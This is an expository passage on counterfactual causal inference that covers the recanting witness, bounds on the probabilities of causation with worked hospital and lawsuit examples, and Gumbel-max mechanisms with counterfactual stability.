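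Nabi and Benkeser look for cases in which something measurable before treatment reveals M_0. One of their examples is chlorinating a town's water. Suppose that, without chlorination, a household's tap water is contaminated if and only if there is a source of contamination upstream. Inspectors could then find out whether a chlorinated household's water would have been contaminated without chlorine by checking for a source upstream. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that such markers exist in most settings.

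Another approach splits the treatment into two components, one that acts only through the mediator and one that acts only in other ways, so that a future trial could vary them separately. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows that, when the noise terms are independent, this approach is closely tied to nested counterfactuals except where the graph contains a "recanting witness".

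### The recanting witness

AZT, a drug for AIDS, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) ask how AZT would affect survival if patients received the antibiotics they would have received without AZT.

If we leave out AZT's other effects, the graph is D → W → Z → U with an extra arrow W → U, where D is the drug, W pneumonia, Z antibiotics and U the outcome. (U is short for utility here, not a noise variable.) Assume that all the noise is independent. The quantity we want is U_{1,Z_0}, the outcome with the drug and with the antibiotics the patient would have received without it. Unnesting and splitting into groups gives

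P(U_{1,Z_0} = u) = Σ P(W_1=w, W_0=w′) · P(Z_{w′}=z) · P(U_{w,z}=u)

where the sum runs over w, w′ and z. Experiments give the last two factors. The first is the share of patients who would have pneumonia status w with the drug and w′ without it, which is a coupling of two responses of the same variable, just like q.

The two coins from earlier show how much this can matter. Suppose the pneumonia rate is 50% with the drug and 50% without it, doctors give antibiotics to exactly those patients who have pneumonia, and patients do well if and only if their treatment matches their condition. In one model, the drug has no effect on who gets pneumonia. In the other, it prevents pneumonia in everyone who would otherwise have had it and causes it in everyone else. Every experiment has the same results in both models. But if all patients take the drug and receive antibiotics only if they would have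 received them without it, everyone does well in the first model and nobody does in the second.

Pneumonia is called the recanting witness because it has to affect the outcome as if the patient had taken the drug, and affect the doctors' decisions as if she hadn't. Avin and colleagues prove a general rule for effects along chosen paths, where the other paths stay as they would be without the treatment. Experiments cannot settle the effect if the treatment reaches some variable W along a chosen path, and W then leads to the outcome both along a chosen path and along one that isn't chosen. If the model is Markovian, experiments can settle the effect in every other case.

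AZT can also cause headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. In the example, headaches affect survival only through the painkillers. If we hold painkillers at their no-AZT level, we block every path from AZT to survival through headache. We then need to know only how headache responds without AZT, so experiments settle the question.

Some questions about paths remain answerable despite a variable like pneumonia. Suppose AZT also affected the prescribing of antibiotics directly, for example because of a hospital rule. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes an effect that follows only the direct route from treatment to the later mediator, here antibiotics, and on to the outcome. The earlier mediator, pneumonia, keeps its untreated value, so the effect never requires both its treated and untreated values for the same patient.

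Andrews and Didelez note that some stronger assumptions settle even the recanting cases, such as assuming that the treatment changes the witness by the same amount in everyone, as in a linear model, or that patients keep the same rank on the witness with and without treatment. Either assumption fixes the coupling that the experiments do not determine. The same problem affects claims about artificial agents, because Everitt and colleagues define an agent's incentive to control a variable with a nested counterfactual of this form.

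## How far the probabilities of causation can be bounded

When experiments leave a coupling open, researchers can still work out the smallest and the largest value that a counterfactual probability could have. They have done this most thoroughly for three quantities that Pearl defined in 1999, the probabilities of causation. For a cause X and an effect Y that each either occur or do not:

- The probability of necessity is P(Y_0=0 | X=1, Y=1). Among cases where both cause and effect occurred, it is the chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause.
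- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y_1=1 | X=0, Y=0). Among cases where neither occurred, it is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is P(Y_1=1, Y_0=0), the share of the whole population for whom the effect occurs with the cause and not without it. In the 70/50 trial this was q.

The equations of the hospital's drug model gave a probability of 30 per cent for necessity (the treated survivor), about 2 per cent for sufficiency (the patients who went without the drug and died) and 7.5 per cent for both together. Courts mostly care about necessity, because they have to decide whether the damage would have happened without the act. A doctor with a sick, untreated patient cares about sufficiency.

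### What a trial allows

The table for the 70/50 trial put q between 0.2 and 0.5 and the probability of necessity between about 0.29 and 0.71. For any recovery rates p₁ with treatment and p₀ without it, the same rule, that no share can be negative, gives

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ q ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀),

and because a coin decides who gets the treatment, we can divide q by p₁ to get the probability of necessity. Dividing by 1 − p₀ gives the probability of sufficiency, which is 0.4 to 1 in the 70/50 trial.

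The lower limit for necessity is 1 − p₀/p₁, or zero if that is negative. It exceeds one half exactly when the treatment more than doubles the rate. If only 30 per cent of patients had recovered without treatment, at least 57 per cent of the treated patients who recovered would have done so because of the treatment, whatever the coupling. A court asking whether a cause more likely than not made the difference could then answer yes without knowing how individuals respond. When the rate less than doubles, the lower limit does not settle the question.

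### Adding the hospital's records

Suppose a researcher has the hospital's records and the results of a trial of its drug, but not the equations. In the trial, 25 per cent survive with the drug and 40 per cent without it. From the trial alone, the probability of necessity for a patient whose own physician prescribed the drug could be anywhere between 0 and 1, because the trial gives no information about which patients physicians choose to treat. The records alone do not narrow this range either, because they do not include how the treated patients would have done without the drug.

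In the 1990s Balke and Pearl turned this kind of problem into a linear program, a search for the smallest and largest value of a sum whose unknown terms must satisfy a list of linear equations. The unknowns here are eight shares: the four kinds of patient (always survive, survive only if treated, survive only if untreated, never survive), each split by whether the patient's own physician would prescribe the drug. The data supply the equations:

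- From the trial, "always" and "only if treated" add up to 25 per cent of all patients, and "always" and "only if untreated" add up to 40 per cent.
- From the records of those who took the drug, "always" and "only if treated" add up to 21.5 per cent of all patients, and the other two kinds to 7.5 per cent.
- From the records of those who did not, "always" and "only if untreated" add up to 22.7 per cent, and the other two kinds to 48.3 per cent.

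No share can be negative. A computer then looks for the smallest and largest possible share of patients who survive only if treated.

With two values for each variable, we can also solve the program by hand. Physicians treat 29 per cent of patients. By the subtraction in the previous section, 17.3 of those 29 points would survive without the drug, and the records show that 21.5 survive with it. We therefore have both survival totals for this group, as in a trial. At least 4.2 points (21.5 − 17.3) survive only because of the drug, and at most 11.7 points (29 − 17.3) do, because no more than that would have died without it. Dividing these by 21.5 gives a probability of necessity between 20 and 54 per cent, and the true figure is 30 per cent.

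Tian and Pearl solved the program in general in 2000. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, restate their limits for necessity:

- lower limit: [P(Y=1) − P(Y_0=1)] / P(X=1, Y=1), or 0 if that is larger;
- upper limit: [P(Y_0=0) − P(X=0, Y=0)] / P(X=1, Y=1), or 1 if that is smaller.

For the hospital these are (0.442 − 0.400) / 0.215 and (0.600 − 0.483) / 0.215, the same 20 and 54 per cent. To bound necessity and sufficiency together, we calculate separate ranges for the treated and untreated patients and add them. This gives 4.2 to 15.2 per cent, compared with 0 to 25 from the trial alone. The limits are sharp, meaning that for every value between them there is a model that fits both the trial and the records, so only further data or assumptions can narrow them.

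The method assumes that the trial and the records describe the same population, and that the drug works the same way whether people choose it or are assigned it at random.

### A lawsuit

Tian and Pearl illustrate their bounds with a lawsuit and invented figures. A man has died after choosing to take a drug, and his family sues the manufacturer. The figures cover a clinical trial with a thousand people in each arm, and records of a thousand people who chose the drug and a thousand who declined it.

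| | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Chose the drug | Declined it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

Neither source looks bad for the manufacturer. In the trial, the drug raises the death rate from 1.4 to 1.6 per cent. If the dead man had been a trial participant, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 12.5 per cent (0.002 / 0.016) to 100 per cent. In the records, people who take the drug die far less often than people who don't.

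Consider all 2,000 people in the records together.

1. The trial's rate without the drug is 1.4 per cent, so 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it.
2. Among the thousand who declined it, 28 did die.
3. That accounts for all 28, so none of the thousand who chose the drug would have died without it.
4. Two of them died. Both would have lived if they had not taken the drug.

The formula gives the same result. Overall, 30 of 2,000 people died (0.015), and 2 of 2,000 took the drug and died (0.001). The lower limit is (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1, so the probability of necessity is 1. People who chose the drug evidently had almost no risk of dying without it, which is why the records made the drug look protective.

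This conclusion assumes the rates are exact. If 15 people had died in the trial's untreated arm instead of 14, then 30 of the 2,000 would have died without the drug, including two users, who might be the same two users who did die. The lower limit would fall from 1 to 0. If 13 had died, only 26 of the 2,000 would have died without the drug, but 28 did, so the trial and the records would contradict each other. With a true rate of 1.4 per cent, chance would often produce anything from 7 to 21 deaths in an arm of a thousand. The example proves that two sources that are uninformative separately can settle a question together, but a judge should not rely on it with samples of this size.

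Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, work out how much data is needed to estimate such limits. For necessity and sufficiency together, a margin of error of 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence requires at most 1,921 trial participants and as many records, compared with 6,147 in an earlier calculation. The new figure is based on the worst-case variance of the most variable expression in the formula. In simulations with 1,921 of each, the estimated limits clustered tightly around the true ones, while with 120 they scattered widely. This scatter is a better guide than the average error they report, which fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300, because they define that average as the mean of estimate minus truth, so overestimates cancel underestimates.

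The limits on the probability of necessity are harder to estimate because they involve dividing by P(X=1, Y=1), and Cheng and colleagues require that this probability not be close to zero. In the lawsuit it is one in a thousand, so an error of 0.001 in the trial's death rate moves the limit by 1. To bring the error in the limit below 0.05, the untreated arm alone would need about 21 million people.

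### Monotone mechanisms

The range shrinks to a single value if the mechanism is monotone, meaning that treatment harms nobody. In the 70/50 trial, q is then 0.2 and the probability of necessity is 0.29, as in the earlier table.

These are the lowest values the trial allows, and the same holds when records are available. For a binary outcome, assuming monotonicity puts the probability of necessity at the bottom of its range. When the outcome is death, monotonicity means that the drug never saves anyone. Oddly, a manufacturer in court would get the lowest possible probability that its drug was to blame by conceding that the drug never prevented a death.

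Data can refute the assumption. If treatment never harms anyone, then treating everybody must do at least as well as any selective policy, and treating nobody must do no better than one:

P(Y_1=1) ≥ P(Y=1) ≥ P(Y_0=1).

The hospital's drug clearly violates monotonicity, since 25 per cent survive with it and 40 per cent without. Monotonicity can fail in the 70/50 example too, though less obviously. Suppose physicians who prescribe the treatment as they see fit achieve a recovery rate of 80 per cent. That is 10 points higher than if everyone were treated, so they must be withholding the treatment from patients who recover only without it, and these are at least 10 per cent of all patients. Researchers can also rule out monotonicity by repeating the comparison within subgroups, as with the gene in the earlier example.

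Passing all these tests does not establish that the mechanism is monotone. The 70/50 trial passes, but it also fits a model in which 30 per cent of patients recover only if untreated. More data may lower that figure, but it reaches zero only if patients can be divided into groups in each of which everyone recovers with treatment or nobody recovers without it. The users in the lawsuit are such a group because none of them would have died without the drug, so it cannot have saved any of them. But that conclusion depends on a death rate of exactly zero without the drug, and Ibeling and Icard's result implies that no finite trial can establish this. Support for monotonicity has to come from outside the trial, and a treatment with side effects is a poor candidate for the assumption.

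### Covariates

As in the gene example, researchers can narrow the range without assuming anything about the coupling by computing the range for each group of patients and averaging the results. The averaged range always lies inside the range for everyone together. When the gene is taken into account, the probability of necessity is at least one half, which could decide a court case.

In the hospital, knowing patients' blood pressure narrows the bounds much more. Everyone with hypertension survives with the drug, so one of their two potential responses is certain, and 30 per cent of them would die without it. More than 99 per cent of the treated survivors have hypertension. For the few who do not, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1, but they hardly affect the overall probability.

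| | From the equations | Trial alone | Trial and records | With hypertension as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 30% | 0–100% | 20–54% | 29.8–30.4% |
| Sufficiency | 2.2% | 0–100% | 0–7.2% | 1.5–3.8% |
| Both together | 7.5% | 0–25% | 4.2–15.2% | 7.1–8.4% |

Few covariates are informative enough to make an outcome certain. The treatment must also not affect the covariate used to group patients. Otherwise a patient might belong to one group with the treatment and another without it.

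### Incomplete graphs and mediators

Earlier methods often required a complete causal graph and, for several covariates, data on all of them at once. Xie and Li need only enough of the graph to know that the treatment doesn't affect the covariates they use. Their method also works with separate tables, such as one that breaks the trial's results down by age and another by sex. The unknowns in their linear program are the shares of each combination of potential responses, covariates and treatment, and each available table adds equations.

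In a test on 1,000 randomly generated sets of probabilities, using six covariates reduced the average width of the range for the probability of necessity and sufficiency from 0.397 to 0.317. The best single covariate alone reduced it to 0.325, so combining the separate tables added little.

Mediators, the variables through which the treatment acts, can also narrow the bounds, as the infection did in the earlier example. When Xie and Li used a covariate alone, the average width fell from 0.283 to 0.242. Adding a mediator reduced it to 0.231.

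To get this small gain from the mediator, Xie and Li assume that, once we know a patient's covariates and the value her mediator would have with treatment, the value it would have without treatment gives no further information about her outcome with treatment. This is a cross-world independence assumption, like the one behind the mediation formula. A mediator also makes the program harder to solve, because the independence equations contain products of unknowns. Xie and Li warn that a solver may get stuck at a local optimum. The resulting range would be too narrow, which is worse than too wide because it might exclude the true value.

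### More than two values

The number of possible response patterns grows quickly as variables take more values. Balke and Pearl showed in 1994 that 16 patterns are enough for a randomly assigned offer of treatment, a treatment that patients may refuse, and an outcome, when a hidden cause affects both refusal and outcome. Treatment can respond to the offer in four ways, and the outcome can respond to treatment in four ways, which gives 16 combinations. Zhang and colleagues generalise this count to every causal graph whose variables each take finitely many values. Within each set of variables that hidden causes connect, they multiply the numbers of ways in which each variable can respond to its direct causes.

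If three variables with ten values each form a chain and hidden causes connect them all, every noise variable needs 10 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²¹ values. With several independent noise variables, their program also contains products of probabilities, so it is no longer linear. An exact solution may take exponentially long, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it by sampling. They start from a prior distribution over models, update it on the data, draw thousands of models and report the range of the counterfactual probability among them. In one test with three ten-valued variables and 1,000 data points, the range was 0.49 to 0.85 and the true value was 0.64. In a simpler test, they bounded the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient from records alone. The range was 0 to 0.68, the same as Tian and Pearl's formula gives, and the true value was 0.19. With enough data, the sampled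 range approaches the exact one. The data fit every value in the exact range equally well, so any peak in the sampled values reflects the prior.

In *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (2027, first released in August 2026), Shu, Lei and Li derive explicit formulas for treatments and outcomes with several values. Their invented example is a drug against diabetes that people take regularly, occasionally or never. They ask how many people would stay free of diabetes with regular use, develop prediabetes with occasional use, and develop diabetes with none. These outcomes occur in 63, 55 and 56 per cent of people at the respective levels of use. Based on these rates and the records, the share of people with the whole pattern could be anything up to 55 per cent. Taking account of family history lowers the upper limit to 3.3 per cent, because in each of the three family-history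 groups one of the required outcomes, a different one in each group, occurs in only one person in thirty.

Shu and colleagues are too hard on the drug when they conclude that the company's comparisons give limited evidence that it has the claimed effect. If we adjust for family history as they do, their data imply that 56 per cent of people would develop diabetes without the drug and 8 per cent with regular use, so regular use prevents diabetes in at least 48 per cent of people. The 3.3 per cent refers to a pattern that also requires prediabetes with occasional use, which excludes anyone who would stay healthy at that level. With several values there are many such patterns, and we may learn little about whether the treatment helps from a low limit for one of them.

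In simulations, covariates narrowed the bounds on the probabilities of causation in 89 per cent of cases when treatment and outcome each had three values, and in nearly all cases when they had five. A mediator that carries the whole effect narrowed the bounds in 84 per cent of cases with three values but in only about 1 per cent with five. When the treatment also affects the outcome directly, knowing the mediator almost never helped. With four values, it did not narrow the bounds in any of 20 million draws.

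### Continuous outcomes

For outcomes such as weight or blood pressure, the probability of necessity needs thresholds. In *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026) ask how likely it is that a treated person whose outcome reached c₁ would have stayed below c₀ without treatment. If the thresholds are equal, the outcome is in effect a yes-or-no variable, and monotonicity again gives a single value. If c₁ is higher than c₀, monotonicity only narrows the range of possible values, because it means that treatment never lowers anyone's outcome but leaves open how much treatment raises it.

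Their application uses data on 4,642 births in Pennsylvania and counts not smoking as the treatment. Among non-smoking mothers whose babies weighed at least 3,000 grams, the share who would have had a baby below 2,500 grams (the usual definition of low birth weight) if they had smoked is between 6.3 and 14.3 per cent. Assuming that smoking never makes a baby heavier lowers the upper limit to 8.8 per cent. The data do not come from a trial, so these figures depend on the assumption that smokers and non-smokers of the same age, education, marital status, race and so on are otherwise comparable. If that is wrong, the true share may lie outside both ranges.

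Chaoge and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption than monotonicity, that babies who would be heavy if their mothers did not smoke also tend to be heavy if their mothers did. Within a particular family of couplings, this assumption gives a range of 6.3 to 9.7 per cent. Experts who are willing to say how strong the correlation is can narrow the range further.

In their simulations, however, this last step sometimes failed. In one set of nine tests, which varied the type of coupling and the strength of the correlation, the narrow "expert" interval missed the true average every time. In one case it ran from 0.318 to 0.395 when the truth was 0.206. The intervals changed little from one type of coupling to another, which Chaoge and colleagues see as a degree of robustness, but a stable interval is not useful if it misses the true value. The wider interval, which assumed only that the correlation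 was not negative, contained the true value in eight of the nine tests. Maringgele (2025), who compares many of these methods in simulations in the bachelor's thesis *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, likewise warns that limits proven to be the tightest possible under their assumptions can still fail to contain the true value in practice.

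## Gumbel-max models and counterfactual stability

When the range of possible answers is too wide to be useful, researchers often pick one mechanism and calculate a single answer from it. For an outcome with two values, they usually assume that the mechanism is monotone. Many outcomes, such as the next state of a patient in intensive care, have more than two values and no natural order. Oberst and Sontag (2019) proposed a mechanism for these cases in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Some studies of agents' responsibility for bad outcomes rely on it.

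### A race between outcomes

Suppose that outcome j has probability p_j under some treatment. The Gumbel-max mechanism produces a patient's outcome in three steps:

1. For each outcome j, draw a number u_j uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute g_j = −log(−log u_j). The g_j are independent noise variables with what is called the standard Gumbel distribution.
2. Add log p_j to g_j to get a score for each outcome.
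3. The outcome with the highest score occurs: Y = argmax_j (log p_j + g_j).

We can see that this gives each outcome the right probability by rewriting it as a race. The number −log u_j is distributed like an exponential waiting time with an average of 1, so we can treat (−log u_j)/p_j as the time when an alarm clock running at speed p_j rings. The outcome with the highest score has the smallest value of (−log u_j)/p_j, so its clock rings first. Each clock's chance of ringing first is proportional to its speed, so outcome j happens with probability p_j.

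A different treatment changes the speeds of the clocks but not the noise. Statisticians had long used this trick to draw random samples, and economists have a similar model of how consumers choose between products. Oberst and Sontag treated it as the mechanism that produced the outcome. The formula works with any set of probabilities, so a researcher who knows the interventional distributions and can assume that there is no hidden common cause automatically gets a coupling.

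After observing outcome i, we need the distribution of the noise given that i won. The simplest method is to draw noise many times and keep only the draws that produce i. A faster method draws the scores directly. The winning score has a standard Gumbel distribution regardless of which outcome wins. Given that score, the losing scores are independent Gumbel variables, each shifted by its log p_j and truncated above at the winning score. We can therefore draw the winning score, then the losing scores, and subtract each outcome's log-probability from its score to get the noise. Adding the new log-probabilities to this noise and taking the outcome with the highest score gives one draw of the counterfactual outcome.

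### When an outcome may change

Oberst and Sontag chose this mechanism to rule out a certain kind of odd answer. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under one action and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under another. The obvious mechanism draws one uniform number U and divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals of these lengths, in order. If outcome 2 occurred under the first action, U was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the second action, that interval belongs to outcome 3, so outcome 3 would certainly have occurred. This is odd because the second action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Swapping outcomes 3 and 4 on the line, which no experiment could detect, changes the answer to outcome 4, with equal certainty.

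Their condition, counterfactual stability, allows an outcome to change only if the intervention favours the new outcome over the old one. Let p_j be the probability of outcome j under the actual intervention and p′_j its probability under the imagined one. If outcome i occurred, then for every other outcome j,

p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j implies that j would not have occurred under the other intervention.

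The first ordering in the example violates this condition, because the ratio is 1 for outcome 2 and about 0.83 for outcome 3.

The proof that Gumbel-max mechanisms are stable takes only a few lines. Suppose that i occurred and that j would have occurred under the other intervention. The same noise must then satisfy both

log p_i + g_i > log p_j + g_j and log p′_j + g_j > log p′_i + g_i.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves log p_i + log p′_j > log p_j + log p′_i, or equivalently p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i. The outcome can therefore change from i to j only if j's ratio is higher than i's. The proof doesn't use the Gumbel distribution, which is needed only to give the outcomes the right probabilities.

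With two outcomes, stability reduces to monotonicity. In the 70/50 trial, treatment multiplies the probability of recovery by 1.4 and the probability of failure by 0.6, so stability implies that the treatment harms nobody and that q = 0.20.

Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Temporal Point Processes*, apply the two-outcome case to events such as infections in an epidemic. They imagine a series of possible infections, each of which occurs with probability proportional to the infection rate at that moment. If a policy had halved the rate, each infection that occurred would still have occurred with probability one half, and no other possible infection would have occurred. They write that the model avoids the problem of non-identifiable counterfactuals, but it does so by assuming monotonicity. That assumption could fail if, for example, a lockdown lowered the overall rate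 but caused the infection of someone who had to stay at home with a sick relative.

The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. A Gumbel-max model of the hospital's drug, fitted only to the trial's survival rates of 25 and 40 per cent, would imply that the drug saves nobody. If the modeller could measure resistance and fitted the same mechanism to each group, the model would reproduce all four kinds of patient exactly, including the 7.5 per cent whom the drug saves. Using Gumbel-max in a coarse model is therefore a different assumption from using it in a finer one, and the two can contradict each other. In the gene example, q is 0.20 without the gene and 0.35 with it.

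### Three stable answers to one question

With three or more outcomes, stability no longer determines the coupling. Suppose 50 per cent of patients recover fully on treatment A, 30 per cent partly and 20 per cent not at all, while on treatment B the figures are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. If a patient took A and recovered partly, stability does not determine the probability that she would have failed to recover on B.

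The ratios are 0.8 for full recovery, 1 for partial recovery and 1.5 for none. Stability lets patients move only towards a higher ratio, so a switch from A to B never improves anyone's outcome. The possible couplings, in per cent of all patients, are:

| | Full on B | Partial on B | None on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full on A | 40 | x | 10 − x | 50 |
| Partial on A | 0 | 30 − x | x | 30 |
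| None on A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

Every x from 0 to 10 satisfies the stability condition. Three mechanisms give three different values:

- If as many patients as possible keep their outcome, x = 0. Everyone who recovered partly on A would also have recovered partly on B.
- Under Gumbel-max, x is about 2.7. The clock for partial recovery has to ring first at both sets of speeds. Treatment A sets the harder condition for beating the clock for full recovery, which must take at least 5/3 as much unscaled waiting time. B sets the harder condition for the third clock, which must take at least as much. The probability of both is 1/(1 + 5/3 + 1) = 3/11, or 27.3 per cent of all patients. The other 2.7 of the 30 points move, which is 9.1 per cent of the patients who recovered partly.
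- If one uniform draw is cut into intervals in the order full, partial, none, then x = 10. Patients who recovered partly on A have draws between 0.5 and 0.8. On B, partial recovery ends at 0.7, so 33.3 per cent of them would not have recovered.

All three are stable for this pair of treatments, and the first and last are the two ends of the stable range. Without stability, the share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the condition rules out a lot. But the 9.1 per cent comes from the Gumbel noise. The table doesn't show that the interval method is unreliable. If we put partial recovery first on the line, the method gives 0 per cent instead of 33.3, and with other probabilities it can violate stability.

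Oberst and Sontag knew of no other mechanism that was stable for every set of probabilities. They suggested that someone find one or prove that none exists, and later researchers found others.

### Sepsis patients in a simulator

Oberst and Sontag built the mechanism to check treatment policies that a computer learns from hospital records. They tested it on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracks four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and doctors can give antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. A patient leaves hospital once all four signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and dies if three or more signs are abnormal at once. Discharge scores +1, death scores −1, and reaching neither within 20 steps scores 0.

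The simulated physicians followed a nearly ideal policy, calculated with full knowledge of the simulator, except that they chose a random alternative 5 per cent of the time. From 1,000 of their patients, Oberst and Sontag estimated how likely each state was to follow each combination of state and treatment. They deliberately hid glucose and diabetes from this model, and a program then learned the policy that looked best in it. They repeated the exercise 100 times, and then again without hiding anything. The average scores, with 95 per cent intervals, were:

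| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, actual score | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) |
| Learned policy, estimated by reweighting the records | 0.61 (−0.42 to 0.99) | 0.58 (−0.23 to 0.92) |
| Learned policy, estimated from the fitted model | 0.81 (0.57 to 0.96) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.73) |
| Learned policy, actual score | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.00) |

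Both estimates made the learned policy look much better than the physicians, although it was much worse. Hiding the two variables was only part of the reason, since the estimates were also far too high when no variables were hidden. A thousand patients is a small sample for a model with 1,440 states.

Oberst and Sontag prove that, whatever the coupling, averaging the counterfactual scores over the observed patients gives the score the fitted model predicts for the new policy. Gumbel-max counterfactuals therefore could not correct that average, but they add a breakdown by patient. For each of 1,000 patients, Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual histories under the learned policy and took the most frequent outcome. Ten per cent of the patients had died under the physicians' treatment but, according to the model, would have been discharged under the learned policy.

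A doctor can check such a claim against the patient's chart. In one case, the learned policy would have stopped treatment early, and all five simulated histories ended in a quick discharge. But the chart showed dangerously low glucose at several later steps. The model's data did not include glucose, so it had learned that patients usually go home when the other three signs are normal and treatment stops.

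This is a sensible use of counterfactuals, because a wrong one wastes only a doctor's time. But the flaw was in the fitted probabilities, and the simulation does not test whether Gumbel-max picks out the right patients. Another coupling would have produced a different list. Oberst and Sontag write that it would be interesting to know how sensitive the imagined histories are to the choice of mechanism.

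### Choosing a mechanism for a purpose

Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, question whether an appealing condition is the right way to choose between causal models. They show that Gumbel-max does not always keep as many outcomes unchanged as possible. In the example, it leaves the outcome unchanged for 87.3 per cent of patients, when 90 per cent is possible. The share it leaves unchanged is always at least half the maximum.

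They also prove that no fixed mechanism reaches the maximum for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. For example, suppose that treatment A splits patients evenly between outcomes 1 and 2, B between 2 and 3, and C between 1 and 3. For any two treatments, half of the patients could have the same outcome on both. If half do on A and B, the patients with outcome 2 on A also have it on B, and the rest go from 1 to 3. If half also do on A and C, the patients with outcome 1 on A also have it on C, and the rest go from 2 to 3. But then nobody has the same outcome on B and C, so the mechanism misses the maximum for that pair.

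Lorberbom and colleagues instead define a large family of mechanisms that includes Gumbel-max. All of them agree on every intervention, and a program searches the family for the one that does best by a chosen standard, mainly the variance of the estimated treatment effect. Simulating two treatments with the same noise helps reduce this variance, and some mechanisms reduce it more than others. In their experiments, the learned mechanisms gave lower-variance estimates than Gumbel-max, including on comparisons not used in training.

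Choosing the coupling with the smallest variance is harmless when estimating averages, because every coupling gives the same average. It is an odd way to answer a question about one patient, though, because the answer depends on how we score the outcomes. If we score full, partial and no recovery as 0, 1 and 2, the variance of the difference between A and B is smallest at x = 10, which gives the 33.3 per cent answer. If we care only about how many patients recover partly, and so score partial recovery as 1 and the other outcomes as 0, the variance is smallest at x = 0. Whether the patient would have recovered can't depend on what a statistician wants to estimate. Lorberbom and colleagues suggest a second reading, in which low variance is an assumption that the treatment effect is spread as evenly as possible over patients. That is at least a claim about the world, though no trial can check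 it.

Another option is to use domain knowledge. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) introduces a principle called counterfactual ordering and trains neural networks to satisfy it. Its experiments test whether networks without the principle produce counterfactuals that conflict with expert knowledge, and measure how accurate the networks are on artificial data with known answers. Another test uses data on twins, treating one twin's features as the other's counterfactual. This test is good only to the extent that twins share the relevant noise.

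In the example with treatments A and B, an expert might know that B is no better than A for any patient. This rules out the same couplings as stability does, and the answer could still be anything from 0 to 33.3 per cent. To get a single number, the expert would need to know something stronger, such as that patients keep their rank from one treatment to the other.

### Bounds over all mechanisms

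In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) study patients whose condition changes over time and is partly hidden from doctors. They look for the smallest and largest values that any mechanism allows, as with the probabilities of causation, instead of choosing one mechanism. They criticise earlier work on sequences of states, including Oberst and Sontag's, for not doing this.

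*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does something similar for decision problems. In a Markov decision process, such as the sepsis model, the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The method replaces each counterfactual transition probability with an interval and looks for the policy with the best worst case. The intervals have exact formulas, so the method does not need to sample Gumbel noise. It ran 4 to 251 times faster than Gumbel-max in five case studies, which included sepsis, an aircraft problem and small grid worlds. Without stability and a further monotonicity assumption, the intervals allow more mechanisms, and the policies did slightly worse in most of the case studies. They still beat the worst-case performance of the Gumbel-max policies.

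The transition probabilities are also uncertain when they are estimated from a limited number of patients. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) addresses both problems. In a Gumbel-max model with the noise fixed, raising a state's own probability never stops that state from being selected, and raising another state's probability never causes it to be selected. The paper uses this property to derive the bounds on a counterfactual probability from the extreme values of the transition probabilities.

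In the three-outcome example, the choice of mechanism creates more uncertainty than sampling error does. Suppose the trial of B had about 320 patients, so that the true share who don't recover could be anywhere from 25 to 35 per cent, and partial recovery stays at 30 per cent. The Gumbel-max answer then lies between 4.8 and 13 per cent, while the full set of stable mechanisms allows anything from 0 to 50 per cent. Even if the rates were known exactly, stable mechanisms would still allow 0 to 33.3 per cent. A researcher who reports only the Gumbel-max range therefore leaves out the larger source of uncertainty.

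### A setting where data can refute stability

Usually nobody can observe the same patient under two treatments, but two doctors can read the same X-ray. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) treats the choice of expert as the intervention and asks what a second expert would have said about a case that only the first one judged. If experts don't talk to each other, an expert's opinion is the same whether or not someone else also gives one. Researchers can therefore ask both experts and observe both potential responses, which makes counterfactual stability testable. It fails, for example, if the second expert is more likely than the first to answer "cat" for images of a certain kind and no more likely to answer "dog", yet on one such image the first answers "cat" and the second answers "dog".

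They tested this on a public collection of small images that people had sorted into ten classes. Removing the images on which everyone agreed and the people who had labelled too few left 1,257 training images, 303 test images and 114 people. They found 352 violations of stability between pairs of people. A program then divided the people into fifteen groups with no violations within any group. Seven groups had only one member.

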